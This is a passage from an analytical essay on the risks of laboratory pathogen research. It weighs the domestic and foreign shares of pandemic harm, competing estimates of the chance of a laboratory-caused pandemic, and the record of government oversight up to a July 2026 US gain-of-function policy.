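Delay can also reduce the eventual number of deaths by giving a country time to vaccinate. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses online searches for mourning and funeral terms in place of missing death records. It estimates that China saved about 1.48 million lives while its pandemic controls were in place, and about 767,000 overall after subtracting the deaths of the following winter. The paper notes that search data give imprecise results.

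Countries that develop or buy vaccines early can expect a smaller share of the deaths that follow, but American data suggest that this effect is hard to isolate. According to Viscusi, the United States had 19% of the world's reported COVID-19 deaths in 2020, 14% in 2021, when vaccines became widely available there, and 22% in 2022. The share fell in 2021 even though American deaths rose from about 356,000 to 491,000, because deaths elsewhere rose faster. In Brazil, for example, they more than doubled. Vaccines very probably saved many American lives in 2021, but the change in the share does not show how many.

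Age matters because COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people. In American data from early 2021, about 17% of people aged 75 or over with a reported infection died, compared with 0.015% of those under 18. Countries with old populations could therefore expect more deaths from the same number of infections. Msemburi and colleagues note that Germany and Iran each had about 83 million people in 2019, but almost two and a half times as many people died in Germany that year, mainly because Germans are older. The 1918 influenza, by contrast, killed many young adults, and a new virus that did the same would shift the harm towards countries with young populations.

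None of these factors would matter in a catastrophe that killed everyone. They also matter little for accidents that end near the laboratory, because the home share is then close to 100% for every country.

### Small releases and pandemics

Several well-known releases did almost all of their harm at home:

- In 1978, smallpox at the University of Birmingham killed a medical photographer and infected her mother, who survived.
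- In 1979, anthrax spores from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, all of them in the area.
- In 2004, infections at a SARS laboratory in Beijing led to nine cases and one death, all in China.
- In 2019, bacteria from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis, nearly all in the city, and nobody reported a death.

In 1977, an influenza strain almost identical to one from the 1950s appeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread worldwide. It was probably linked to research, perhaps to a vaccine trial, but the link is unproved.

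The four local releases stayed local for different reasons. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person and brucellosis rarely does, so those two releases could harm only people exposed to the escaping bacteria. Smallpox and SARS can both spread between people, but health officials found the contacts and stopped the outbreaks. Influenza leaves much less time to find contacts. The pathogens most likely to cause large harm are therefore also the most likely to cross borders.

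This means that the home share for a laboratory is not a single number that applies to each accident it might have. It is an average over all possible accidents, in which each counts in proportion to its expected harm. With two kinds of accident, which have probabilities p₁ and p₂, total harms H₁ and H₂, and home shares s₁ and s₂, the overall share is

s = (p₁H₁s₁ + p₂H₂s₂) / (p₁H₁ + p₂H₂)

As an invented example, suppose that each year a country's laboratories have a 1-in-10 chance of a local release that kills 10 people, all at home, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, 4% of them at home.

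| Event | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected yearly deaths at home | Expected yearly deaths abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local release | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 40 | 960 |
| Both | | | 41 | 960 |

Overall, 4.1% of the expected deaths occur at home, almost the same share as for the pandemic alone. This is because a pandemic kills a million times as many people as a local release, while local releases are only a thousand times more frequent.

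The result does not depend much on the exact chance of a pandemic. If that chance were a hundred times lower, at 1 in a million, the expected deaths would be 1.4 a year at home and 9.6 abroad, so 87% of the harm would still fall abroad. Most of the expected harm would fall at home only if the chance were below about 1 in 9 million.

### Learning from incidents

In this example, a regulator would see about five local releases in 50 years and would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing a pandemic. Nearly everything the regulator learns from experience therefore comes from events that killed a few people, all in its own country.

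If the regulator estimated the danger from these events alone, it would expect one death a year and a home share of 100%. The true figures are 1,001 deaths a year and a home share of 4.1%. The regulator would therefore underestimate both the total harm and the share that falls on foreigners.

The regulator would also badly underestimate the danger to its own country, because 40 of the 41 expected deaths a year at home come from a pandemic that has not happened yet. A government that cared only about its own residents, and learned only from past incidents, would count just one of those 41 deaths. Weak rules are therefore poor evidence that a government has knowingly put its own interests ahead of other countries', because it may have misjudged those interests.

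Waiting for more evidence of the same kind would not help much. After 50 years without a pandemic, we could be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about 6%, which is 600 times the 1 in 10,000 chance in the example. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a pandemic. Pooling the records of many laboratories shortens the wait, but only if they do similar work, and few laboratories have ever worked on enhanced pathogens.

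Regulators might not learn what they need to know even from a pandemic, because its origin can remain uncertain. Nearly half a century after the 1977 influenza pandemic, nobody has proved where it came from, and the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. Local releases do less harm but are easier to trace, because the victims live or work near the source. Investigators can find the fault, and governments have sometimes tightened their rules afterwards.

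Small incidents are still useful because they show how often pathogens escape and through which faults in equipment or procedure, but they do not show how far a more contagious pathogen would have spread from the same fault. To estimate that, the regulator has to combine the escape rate with a model of transmission, such as the one by Merler and colleagues, and accept an answer that is much less certain than a count of past deaths.

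## Testing whether harm at home is enough to justify strict control

Whether the harm at home alone is enough to justify rejecting a project depends largely on how likely the laboratory is to start a pandemic, and published estimates of that chance differ by a factor of millions.

### Two estimates of the chance of a pandemic

Researchers usually estimate the chance of a laboratory starting a pandemic by multiplying how often a laboratory worker catches a pathogen by the chance that such an infection would spread out of control. The best-known calculation is in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014), which supported a funding pause that the American government had just announced.

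The first step uses reports from American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, these recorded four infections at biosafety level 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. The second step uses a range of 5% to 60% from models of how influenza spreads, including the one by Merler and colleagues. Multiplying the two gives a chance of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, or between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

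Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a laboratory strain would infect the same share and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) gives corrected estimates of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths in a pandemic, and 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. If Americans died in proportion to their share of the world's population, 86 to 69,000 of those expected deaths would be American.

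Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and gave reasons it could be too high or too low. It may be too high because most of this work is done in laboratories with better protection than ordinary level 3, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It may be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, while the count of four infections excludes them. Records from another American institute gave a higher rate, about one infection for every 100 years of full-time work.

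Fouchier, whose team had made one of the ferret-transmissible viruses, answered in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He argued that historical averages are a poor guide to the risk at a laboratory built for this purpose. He calculated that an infection at his own laboratory in Rotterdam would spread to others far less than once in 33 billion years at the higher-risk end of his range, and once in 400 billion years at the lower end.

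### Where the gap comes from

Fouchier estimates that an infection is about 2,000 times less likely than in the 2014 calculation, and that its spread is about 20,000 times less likely. Multiplied together, these make his combined probability about 40 million times lower. The table lists the steps that account for this difference, along with the main objections Lipsitch and Inglesby raise in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

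| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counting by worker, with 10 workers instead of the average 34 | 3.4 | People with approved access may spend little time in the laboratory |
| Counting only infections with viruses | 4 | Nothing shows that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
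| Vaccinating staff | 2.9 | The starting rate already reflects vaccination against many pathogens |
| Giving antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The starting rate already reflects prompt treatment, and staff may not notice the exposure |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated staff | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantining exposed staff | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and quarantine needs someone to notice the exposure |
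| A virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what could spread between people |

The second step contains a statistical mistake. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so Fouchier concluded that the rate for viruses must be below 1 in 2,044 laboratory-years. When no infections occur in N laboratory-years, the usual 95% upper limit is 3/N, not 1/N, which here gives 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby started from. Even this limit is too low, because many of the laboratory-years were spent on bacteria.

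The two factors of 100 matter most. Fouchier reasoned that a worker in quarantine would meet at most one other person, instead of about 100. This is sensible if somebody knows that the worker needs quarantine. But in three incidents at the United States Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff moved material out of high containment because they wrongly believed that it was harmless or did not contain a dangerous strain of influenza. In a case like that, the people exposed work in a different laboratory, and they may have no vaccine and no reason to take drugs or stay at home.

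Multiplying the factors together assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but several of them fail together if nobody notices an exposure, which is plausible. Suppose that staff miss one exposure in ten, that vaccination does not make an infected worker less infectious, and that Fouchier's other figures are right. The chance of a pandemic is then between 1 in 80 million and 1 in 7 million a year, about 5,000 times higher than Fouchier calculated. This is still about 8,000 times lower than the estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby, so the quality of a laboratory may matter a great deal.

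Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, made a similar attempt in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015). Klotz accepted Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year for the sake of argument, but assumed a 10% chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic. If a pandemic killed 140 million people, each laboratory would cause an expected 14 deaths a year. Klotz remarked that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with such a toll. The result depends on the 10% figure, which ignores all the measures that Fouchier had counted as reducing onward spread. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015), Fouchier did not accept such arguments as grounds for restricting a line of research.

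According to Farquhar and colleagues, Gryphon Scientific concluded in its 2016 assessment for the US government that the risks from deliberate misuse looked at least as large as those from accidents. If so, an estimate that covers only accidents leaves out at least half of the risk.

A loss measured in one country can go straight into a national calculation, without an estimate of the home share.

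### The test with American losses only

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, while the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million. The $16 trillion figure may therefore be too low even for COVID-19, and an influenza strain as deadly as Lipsitch and Inglesby feared could be far worse.

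Multiplying $16 trillion by the yearly chance of a pandemic gives the expected American loss per laboratory-year. The last two columns of the table show the worldwide loss if the United States bore 25% or 4% of the harm, the two shares used in earlier examples.

| Estimate | Chance per laboratory-year | American loss | Worldwide loss, s = 0.25 | Worldwide loss, s = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 1 in 1,000 | $16 billion | $64 billion | $400 billion |
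| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 1 in 10,000 | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $40 billion |
| Klotz, with Fouchier's infection rate | 1 in 10 million | $1.6 million | $6.4 million | $40 million |
| Fouchier, high | 1 in 33 billion | About $500 | About $1,900 | About $12,000 |

The choice of probability estimate changes the loss by a factor of millions, while counting the harm abroad changes it by a factor of 4 to 25. Anyone judging whether a project is too dangerous should therefore usually start with the probability.

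Suppose a project is worth $10 million a year to the United States and nothing to anyone else. The American government should refuse it if the chance of a pandemic is above 1 in 1.6 million a year. If 4% of the harm would fall on the United States, the best limit for the world is 1 in 40 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate of the risk is 160 times the American limit, so harm to Americans alone is enough reason to refuse the project. Fouchier's estimate is about 1/800 of the worldwide limit, which would make the project acceptable even after counting harm to other countries.

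The home share changes the answer only if the true chance lies between the two limits, as Klotz's figure does. At a chance of 1 in 10 million, the United States would expect to lose $1.6 million and gain $10 million, while the world would expect to lose $40 million. The home share still matters because the true chance could plausibly lie in the middle of the range, especially for a well-run laboratory.

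A government that is unsure which estimate is right should average them, weighting each by the chance it gives that estimate of being right. Suppose it gives Fouchier's estimate a 99% chance and the lower estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby a 1% chance. The average chance of a pandemic is then about 1 in a million, and the expected American loss is $16 million per laboratory-year. Nearly all of that loss comes from the Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate, which the government thinks is probably wrong.

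Anyone can influence this average by publishing an alarming number, so the government has to ask whether the higher estimate deserves a weight of even 1%. For a typical laboratory it probably does, since the infection rate comes from records and the range for onward spread is close to what Merler and colleagues found. The case is weaker for a laboratory with all the precautions used in Rotterdam, although the objections to Fouchier's factors make the higher estimate hard to rule out.

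Fouchier's figure is also a poor argument against strict control, because it assumes such control is already in place. His laboratory kept the virus in airtight cabinets, vaccinated its staff and admitted only trained people, and American inspectors visited every three years. He considered restarting the research acceptable only in laboratories with comparable conditions. The disagreement is about whether strict conditions are enough or governments should stop the experiments altogether.

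Harm at home is enough to justify cheap precautions over most of the range of risk estimates. Weekly staff testing, assumed to cost $104,000 a year and cut the risk by a third, is worth it for the United States alone if the starting risk is above about 1 in 50 million per laboratory-year. Klotz's estimate is above that threshold, but Fouchier's is not.

### How large the benefits would have to be

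The $10 million benefit is invented, and advocates of the research would say that it is far too low. Fouchier notes that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the last century, so the chance of one in any year is about 3.3%. If a natural pandemic would harm the United States as much as one from a laboratory, a project with a 0.01% risk needs to reduce the expected harm from natural pandemics by only 0.3% for its benefit to equal its expected harm. This is probably the best argument for the research, and counting only Americans does not weaken it, because both kinds of pandemic would affect the United States in much the same way.

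The required benefit is higher for the research as a whole. Klotz (2019) counted at least fourteen institutions worldwide that had made avian influenza viruses able to spread through the air. If each had a yearly risk of 0.01%, their work would have to reduce the expected loss from natural pandemics by about 4%. At 0.1% each, the required reduction would be about 42%.

Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the experiments could achieve much of this. They argued that looking for dangerous mutations in wild viruses is unreliable because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. One mutation that had appeared repeatedly in the H5N1 experiments was also found in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus, but didn't make it more harmful or more transmissible. Nobody has identified a pandemic influenza strain before its pandemic began. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1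 vaccine before the experiments.

They also argued that a dangerous experiment should be compared with other uses of the same money. If a funder can spend it on safer influenza research or better vaccines, the experiment's benefit is only what it adds beyond those alternatives. In their reply to Fouchier, they acknowledged that American officials had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the mutations there, but they saw no evidence that relying on these markers had led to better decisions.

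Rich countries may receive more than their share of any benefits. At a 2014 symposium summarised in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin said that a pandemic would threaten everybody, but the benefits would go disproportionately to people with better access to health care. If she is right, b is larger than s for a country such as the United States, and its national calculation will be too permissive.

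Charo also observed that many experiments fall in a grey zone where people disagree about whether the benefits exceed the risks. These experiments will go ahead if the government must show that they are too dangerous, but not if researchers must show that they are worth the risk. The grey zone is large because the probabilities are so uncertain.

### Shulman and Thornley's argument for preventing catastrophes

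Shulman and Thornley apply a similar test to a wider set of dangers. They argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people, even if it counts only the benefit to Americans. The argument has six steps:

1. They take Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for a catastrophe from AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade.
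2. They propose a package of precautions, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
3. They assume that the package would reduce the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. For 330 million Americans, the reduction in risk saves at least 181,500 lives on average.
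5. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the American transport department uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
6. They assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still more than $400 billion.

Several of these choices may understate the benefit. With the transport department's main value of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3% and a 0.5-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefit is about 20 times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the result does not depend on concern for future generations. It does not depend on concern for foreigners either, although the same reduction in risk would save at least 5 million lives worldwide, less than 4% of them American.

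The third step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley say that they don't have space for a full defence of the 0.1-point reduction. They ask the reader to imagine many possible worlds like ours, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This restates the assumption more vividly but gives no independent evidence for it. The reduction has to be at least 0.062 points to cover a cost of $400 billion.

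The size of the risk matters for the same reason. If it is 1.85% per decade, the package has to remove only about one-twentieth of it to lower it by 0.1 percentage points. If the true risk is ten times lower, the package has to remove more than half, which is much harder to believe. No catastrophe of this size has ever happened, so the estimates come from judgement, near misses and trends. Shulman and Thornley also cite forecasters and a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes, whose median estimate was a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100. These figures show that others besides Ord think the risk is high, but people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most.

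Most of the risk in the calculation comes from AI and nuclear war, but about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise is for biological threats. On Ord's figure, the risk from engineered pandemics is only about 0.3% per decade. If the benefits are valued in the same way, the biological measures would have to remove about 15% of that risk to be worth their cost. Ord's figure covers only existential catastrophes, so the risk of a pandemic that kills 5 billion people should be higher, and the measures would have to remove a somewhat smaller share of it.

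For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley have a second argument that avoids these estimates. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has happened about once a century, which suggests a yearly chance of about 1%. With the loss put at $16 trillion, lowering that chance by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, is worth up to $32 billion a year to the United States. The biological measures cost less than this, and Shulman and Thornley think they could achieve that reduction. This argument is firmer because it rests on a loss that has actually happened, although the size of the reduction is still an assumption.

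Neither argument directly shows that governments should restrict enhanced pathogen research. Nearly all of the biological spending is on defences, which reduce harm from natural pandemics and deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and do not require anyone to give up an experiment. But the same valuation applies to laboratories, because removing a yearly risk of 0.01 percentage points is worth $1.6 billion to the United States however the government achieves it (see the earlier table).

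### Acting alone or with other countries

Shulman and Thornley also describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and reduce the risk over the decade by the same 0.1 points. On their cautious figures, the United States should not pay for it alone, because the benefit to Americans is only $646 billion. A group of countries that shared the cost could gain more than it spent. If people elsewhere valued their lives as highly as Americans do, partners with a combined population of about 180 million would be enough. Poorer partners would be willing to pay less per person, so their combined population would need to be larger.

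The economist Scott Barrett has argued that one country may gain enough from a global public good to provide it alone, and he gives smallpox eradication as an example. The United States had no smallpox of its own by the middle of the twentieth century, but it kept vaccinating its residents for years because travellers could bring the virus back. Eradication ended the cost of this protection, which saved the country far more than it had contributed to the campaign.

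Controlling a country's own laboratories is easier than eradicating smallpox in one way, because a government can regulate its laboratories without anybody's help, while eradication needed work in every country where the virus remained. But smallpox eradication removed a cost that the government was already paying. If a laboratory in Maryland never does an experiment that would have caused a pandemic, the saving will not appear in any budget, and the Americans who escaped the pandemic will not know it.

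A country acting alone also has to consider whether the research will move. Farquhar and colleagues think that many scientists would rather stay at leading laboratories than follow a project to a country with weaker rules, which would limit the problem. If they are wrong, refusing a project may achieve little. For example, if a refused project has an even chance of restarting abroad in a laboratory twice as dangerous, refusing it does not reduce the expected harm.

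### Whether a price on research would include foreign victims

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed two schemes, compulsory insurance and a public charge, that would let a dangerous project go ahead if it paid for the harm it was expected to cause. Farquhar and colleagues develop both schemes and think the charge works better for deliberate misuse, because a court would struggle to decide whether a terrorist had relied on a particular published paper.

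Farquhar and colleagues want funders to compare a project's merits with its full cost to society. This suggests that the price should include harm to people in other countries, but neither scheme guarantees that it will.

An insurance premium reflects what the insurer expects to pay, so harm to foreign victims raises it only if they can bring a claim and collect. Farquhar and colleagues note that liability laws differ between countries, and that in practice the legislature and the courts would decide how much harm counts. A legislature that wanted to protect its universities could limit claims to its own residents or make it hard for anyone else to sue.

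Insurers would need a cap on liability, which could exclude most domestic victims too. Farquhar and colleagues compare their scheme with the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the nuclear industry jointly covers more than $10 billion in accident liability beyond each operator's own insurance. If a laboratory's liability were capped at $10 billion and its yearly chance of causing a pandemic were 1 in 10,000, a fair premium would be $1 million a year. The expected annual loss to Americans alone would be $1.6 billion. Adding foreign victims would then hardly change the premium.

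A public body setting the charge could decide to count deaths in every country, without waiting for foreigners to sue. It would have to choose which deaths to count and whether to value them all equally. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to answer to the country's own voters, who might prefer a lower charge. But there is a precedent for counting harm abroad. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration included costs to people in other countries when it estimated the harm from carbon dioxide emissions, and that this changed the balance of costs and benefits for important decisions, such as how strictly to regulate power plants.

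Again, the effect of including foreign losses depends on the probability. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate, a full charge for American losses alone would be $1.6 billion a year. No laboratory could pay that, so adding foreign losses would make no difference. With Klotz's figure, the charge would be $1.6 million for American losses and between $6.4 million and $40 million for everyone's. A well-funded project might pay the charge for American losses but give up if it had to pay for everyone's.

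A country could count harm to foreigners when it sets the charge for a research project, yet keep all the money in its own treasury. The charge could still stop a dangerous project, but if the project went ahead and caused a pandemic, victims abroad would have no claim on the money unless the law gave them one. Selgelid argues that research is harder to justify ethically when the people it harms get no compensation.

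Both schemes could also discourage laboratories from reporting accidents if they expect to pay more afterwards, and others would then not learn from the mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that insurers or assessors should not raise the price because of recent accidents. To reach laboratories in countries without such a scheme, they propose that leading journals require proof of insurance before publishing some kinds of paper.

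## Checking the argument against the record of government oversight

If governments mainly count harm to their own people, we would expect them to tighten laboratory rules after an accident or a scare at home and to give harm abroad less weight. The record broadly fits both predictions. The first is the weaker test, because even a government that cared equally about everyone would learn most from accidents in its own laboratories.

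### Rules that followed accidents at home

Britain changed its rules twice after smallpox escaped from a laboratory. In 1973 a laboratory assistant in London caught the virus, and two people visiting another patient on her hospital ward caught it from her and died. The government held an inquiry and set up an advisory group on dangerous pathogens. Inspectors from this group later let smallpox research continue at a Birmingham laboratory that fell short of the safety standards of the time.

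The Birmingham photographer, Janet Parker, worked on the floor above that laboratory. She fell ill in August 1978 and died in September. An official inquiry found serious faults in the laboratory's procedures, and the safety regulator prosecuted the university, but magistrates acquitted it in 1979. In 1981, after this second accident, new regulations replaced advice with a legal requirement that laboratories notify the regulator before working with the most dangerous pathogens.

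Parker's death also made people in other countries safer. WHO was already asking laboratories to give up their smallpox stocks, and the outbreak made them much easier to persuade. By 1984 only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet, officially kept the virus.

China acted faster. In the spring of 2004, researchers at a national virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, probably from virus that staff wrongly believed they had killed. Officials closed the institute, and the head of the national disease control centre resigned in July. In November the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on laboratory biosafety. These divided pathogens into four classes and required official approval for experiments on the most dangerous ones. Singapore, where a student had caught SARS in a laboratory in 2003, passed a law on dangerous biological agents in 2005.

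It is hard to say how much of this the laboratory infections caused. The natural SARS epidemic of 2003 had killed about 350 people in mainland China and 33 in Singapore, so both governments already had good reason to fear the virus. But the infections seem to have had less effect in countries where they did not happen. The United States added the SARS virus to its list of controlled agents only in 2012, eight years after the Beijing outbreak.

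In October 2014, the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS (a related coronavirus disease) more harmful or transmissible. The pause followed a series of safety lapses at government laboratories in which nobody fell ill. In June, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revealed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory near Washington, and the CDC disclosed that it had sent out an influenza sample contaminated with H5N1. The CDC stopped moving material out of its high-containment laboratories.

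The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) attributes the pause to these accidents and the debate over the H5N1 ferret experiments, and notes that the accidents and the debate were unrelated. The accidents involved ordinary mistakes with known pathogens, whereas the pause applied to experiments that create new ones. An institute within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. NIH later exempted some of the work.

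Harm at home does not always lead to stricter rules. After anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and continued its weapons programme. The 1977 influenza pandemic may have done more harm than all other known releases combined, but because nobody could prove where it came from, it apparently led no government to tighten its rules. The prediction works best when the public learns about an accident and can connect it to a particular laboratory.

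### American rules from 2017 to 2025

The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department (HHS) adopted a review process for proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. The White House had published guidance for all federal agencies that January, but only HHS set up a process that followed it.

Few projects reached this review, and by 2022 HHS had publicly reported only three. One reason is that the process covered work on pathogens already likely to spread widely and cause serious disease, so an experiment that began with a milder virus could fall outside it. Another is that funding officials decided which proposals to send. The public could not easily check their decisions. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that HHS told other parts of the government how many higher-risk projects it had and how it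 managed their risks, but did not share this information more widely.

A project in China shows how much the reach of oversight depended on definitions. In 2014 NIH began funding the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there took spike proteins, which help a virus enter cells, from eight coronaviruses and put them into another bat virus, WIV1. They showed that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Critics said that the pause should have covered this work and that HHS should have reviewed it under the 2017 process. Defenders replied that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly concluded that neither set of rules applied.

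In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy that merged the review of enhanced pathogens with older rules on research that others could misuse. Institutions had a year to prepare, and NIH's *News & Announcements* gave the starting date as 6 May 2025. On 5 May, the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House's science policy office (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Two months later, the Congressional Research Service (2025) still found it unclear which rules applied in the meantime. The Department of Agriculture treated the order as overriding the 2024 policy. As a result, the 2024 policy has almost no record of reviews to assess.

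NIH (2025) announced on 18 June that it would carry out the order immediately and end its support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight. The University of Maine told its researchers that other projects that met the definition would only be suspended until a new policy was in place. In July, the American Society for Microbiology, ASM (2025), wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to protest against the suspension of dozens of grants.

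The old process led to three reported reviews in about five years, while the new order stopped dozens of projects within weeks. The experiments had not become that much more dangerous in between, so either the old process had missed a lot of risky work or the new order stopped a lot of safe work. Probably both are partly true.

### The policy of July 2026

OSTP was due to deliver the new policy in early September 2025 but approved it only on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Earlier rules had relied on lists of pathogens. The new policy instead considers what an experiment might produce. Research on a biological agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

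1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in normal life;
2. weakening the immune response to the agent or the protection that a vaccine gives;
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
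6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reconstructing an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". This condition matters because many routine experiments produce one of the seven outcomes. For example, microbiologists often make harmless laboratory bacteria resistant to an antibiotic so that they can pick out the cells they have altered.

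The policy sorts research into four groups:

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Research that might become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after review by a new national body |
| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad by an institution or individual of concern | Banned |
| Other international research that could pose a threat, in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

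The new review body will include experts in microbiology, biosafety, security, law enforcement and ethics. It should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 for work that is urgent in an emergency or critical to national security. The funding agency then decides. The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations and may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered. One possible weakness is that the agencies that fund the research will also set up the body.

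The body has to make sure that a project will not turn into banned research, so a researcher can't get approval for a banned experiment by offering better equipment or more training. The insurance and charging schemes of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead let such an experiment go ahead at a price. A ban makes sense if the expected harm is greater than any plausible benefit. That may be true on Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates of the risk, but not on Fouchier's.

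A researcher who discovers that a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal grants and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years.

The ban on funding in countries of concern applies to all life sciences research, including crop genetics as well as influenza. Accident risk cannot explain a rule that broad, and competition and national security probably matter more. For research in other countries, officials must check that the institution meets American safety standards. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) described the policy as prohibiting high-risk work in countries that lack adequate oversight. However, the policy allows such work after an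 assessment, unless it falls under one of the two bans.

Even a selfish US government has reason to be strict about research it funds abroad, because the host country gets some of the benefits while the danger still reaches Americans.

**Privately funded research.** According to the policy's first footnote, ending all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would require further legislation. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must report any such work they do with other funds. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, although refusing may count against them if they later apply for a grant or contract. Executive Order 14292 had called for an OSTP strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service. The July policy leaves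 that strategy to a working group.

The gap in oversight of private laboratories could be large. Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, though much less of this is likely to involve enhanced pathogens. An escaped virus is equally dangerous to Americans whoever paid for the experiment, so a government that wanted only to protect its own people would want to cover private laboratories too. The gap more likely reflects the limits of presidential power, since a president can attach conditions to grants without a new law but generally cannot ban private research.

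The ban also does not cover work done entirely on computers, even if it designs a new agent, unless the work involves an entity of concern. But anyone who wants federal money to make that agent in a laboratory has to follow the policy. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor how biology and AI are developing together.

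### Whose harm the policy counts

The policy's introduction describes dangerous gain-of-function research as a threat to Americans and to national security. HHS, in a joint statement with the education department, called the policy "an America First approach to scientific research". The joint statement also says that better safety standards would make the world safer. Both documents urge other countries to end such gain-of-function research, though a purely selfish government would do the same.

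The definition of "significant negative societal consequences" is less clearly national. It covers substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, and gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. It does not specify whose health system or economy, so a university comparing a project's risks and benefits has no instruction on whether to count deaths abroad.

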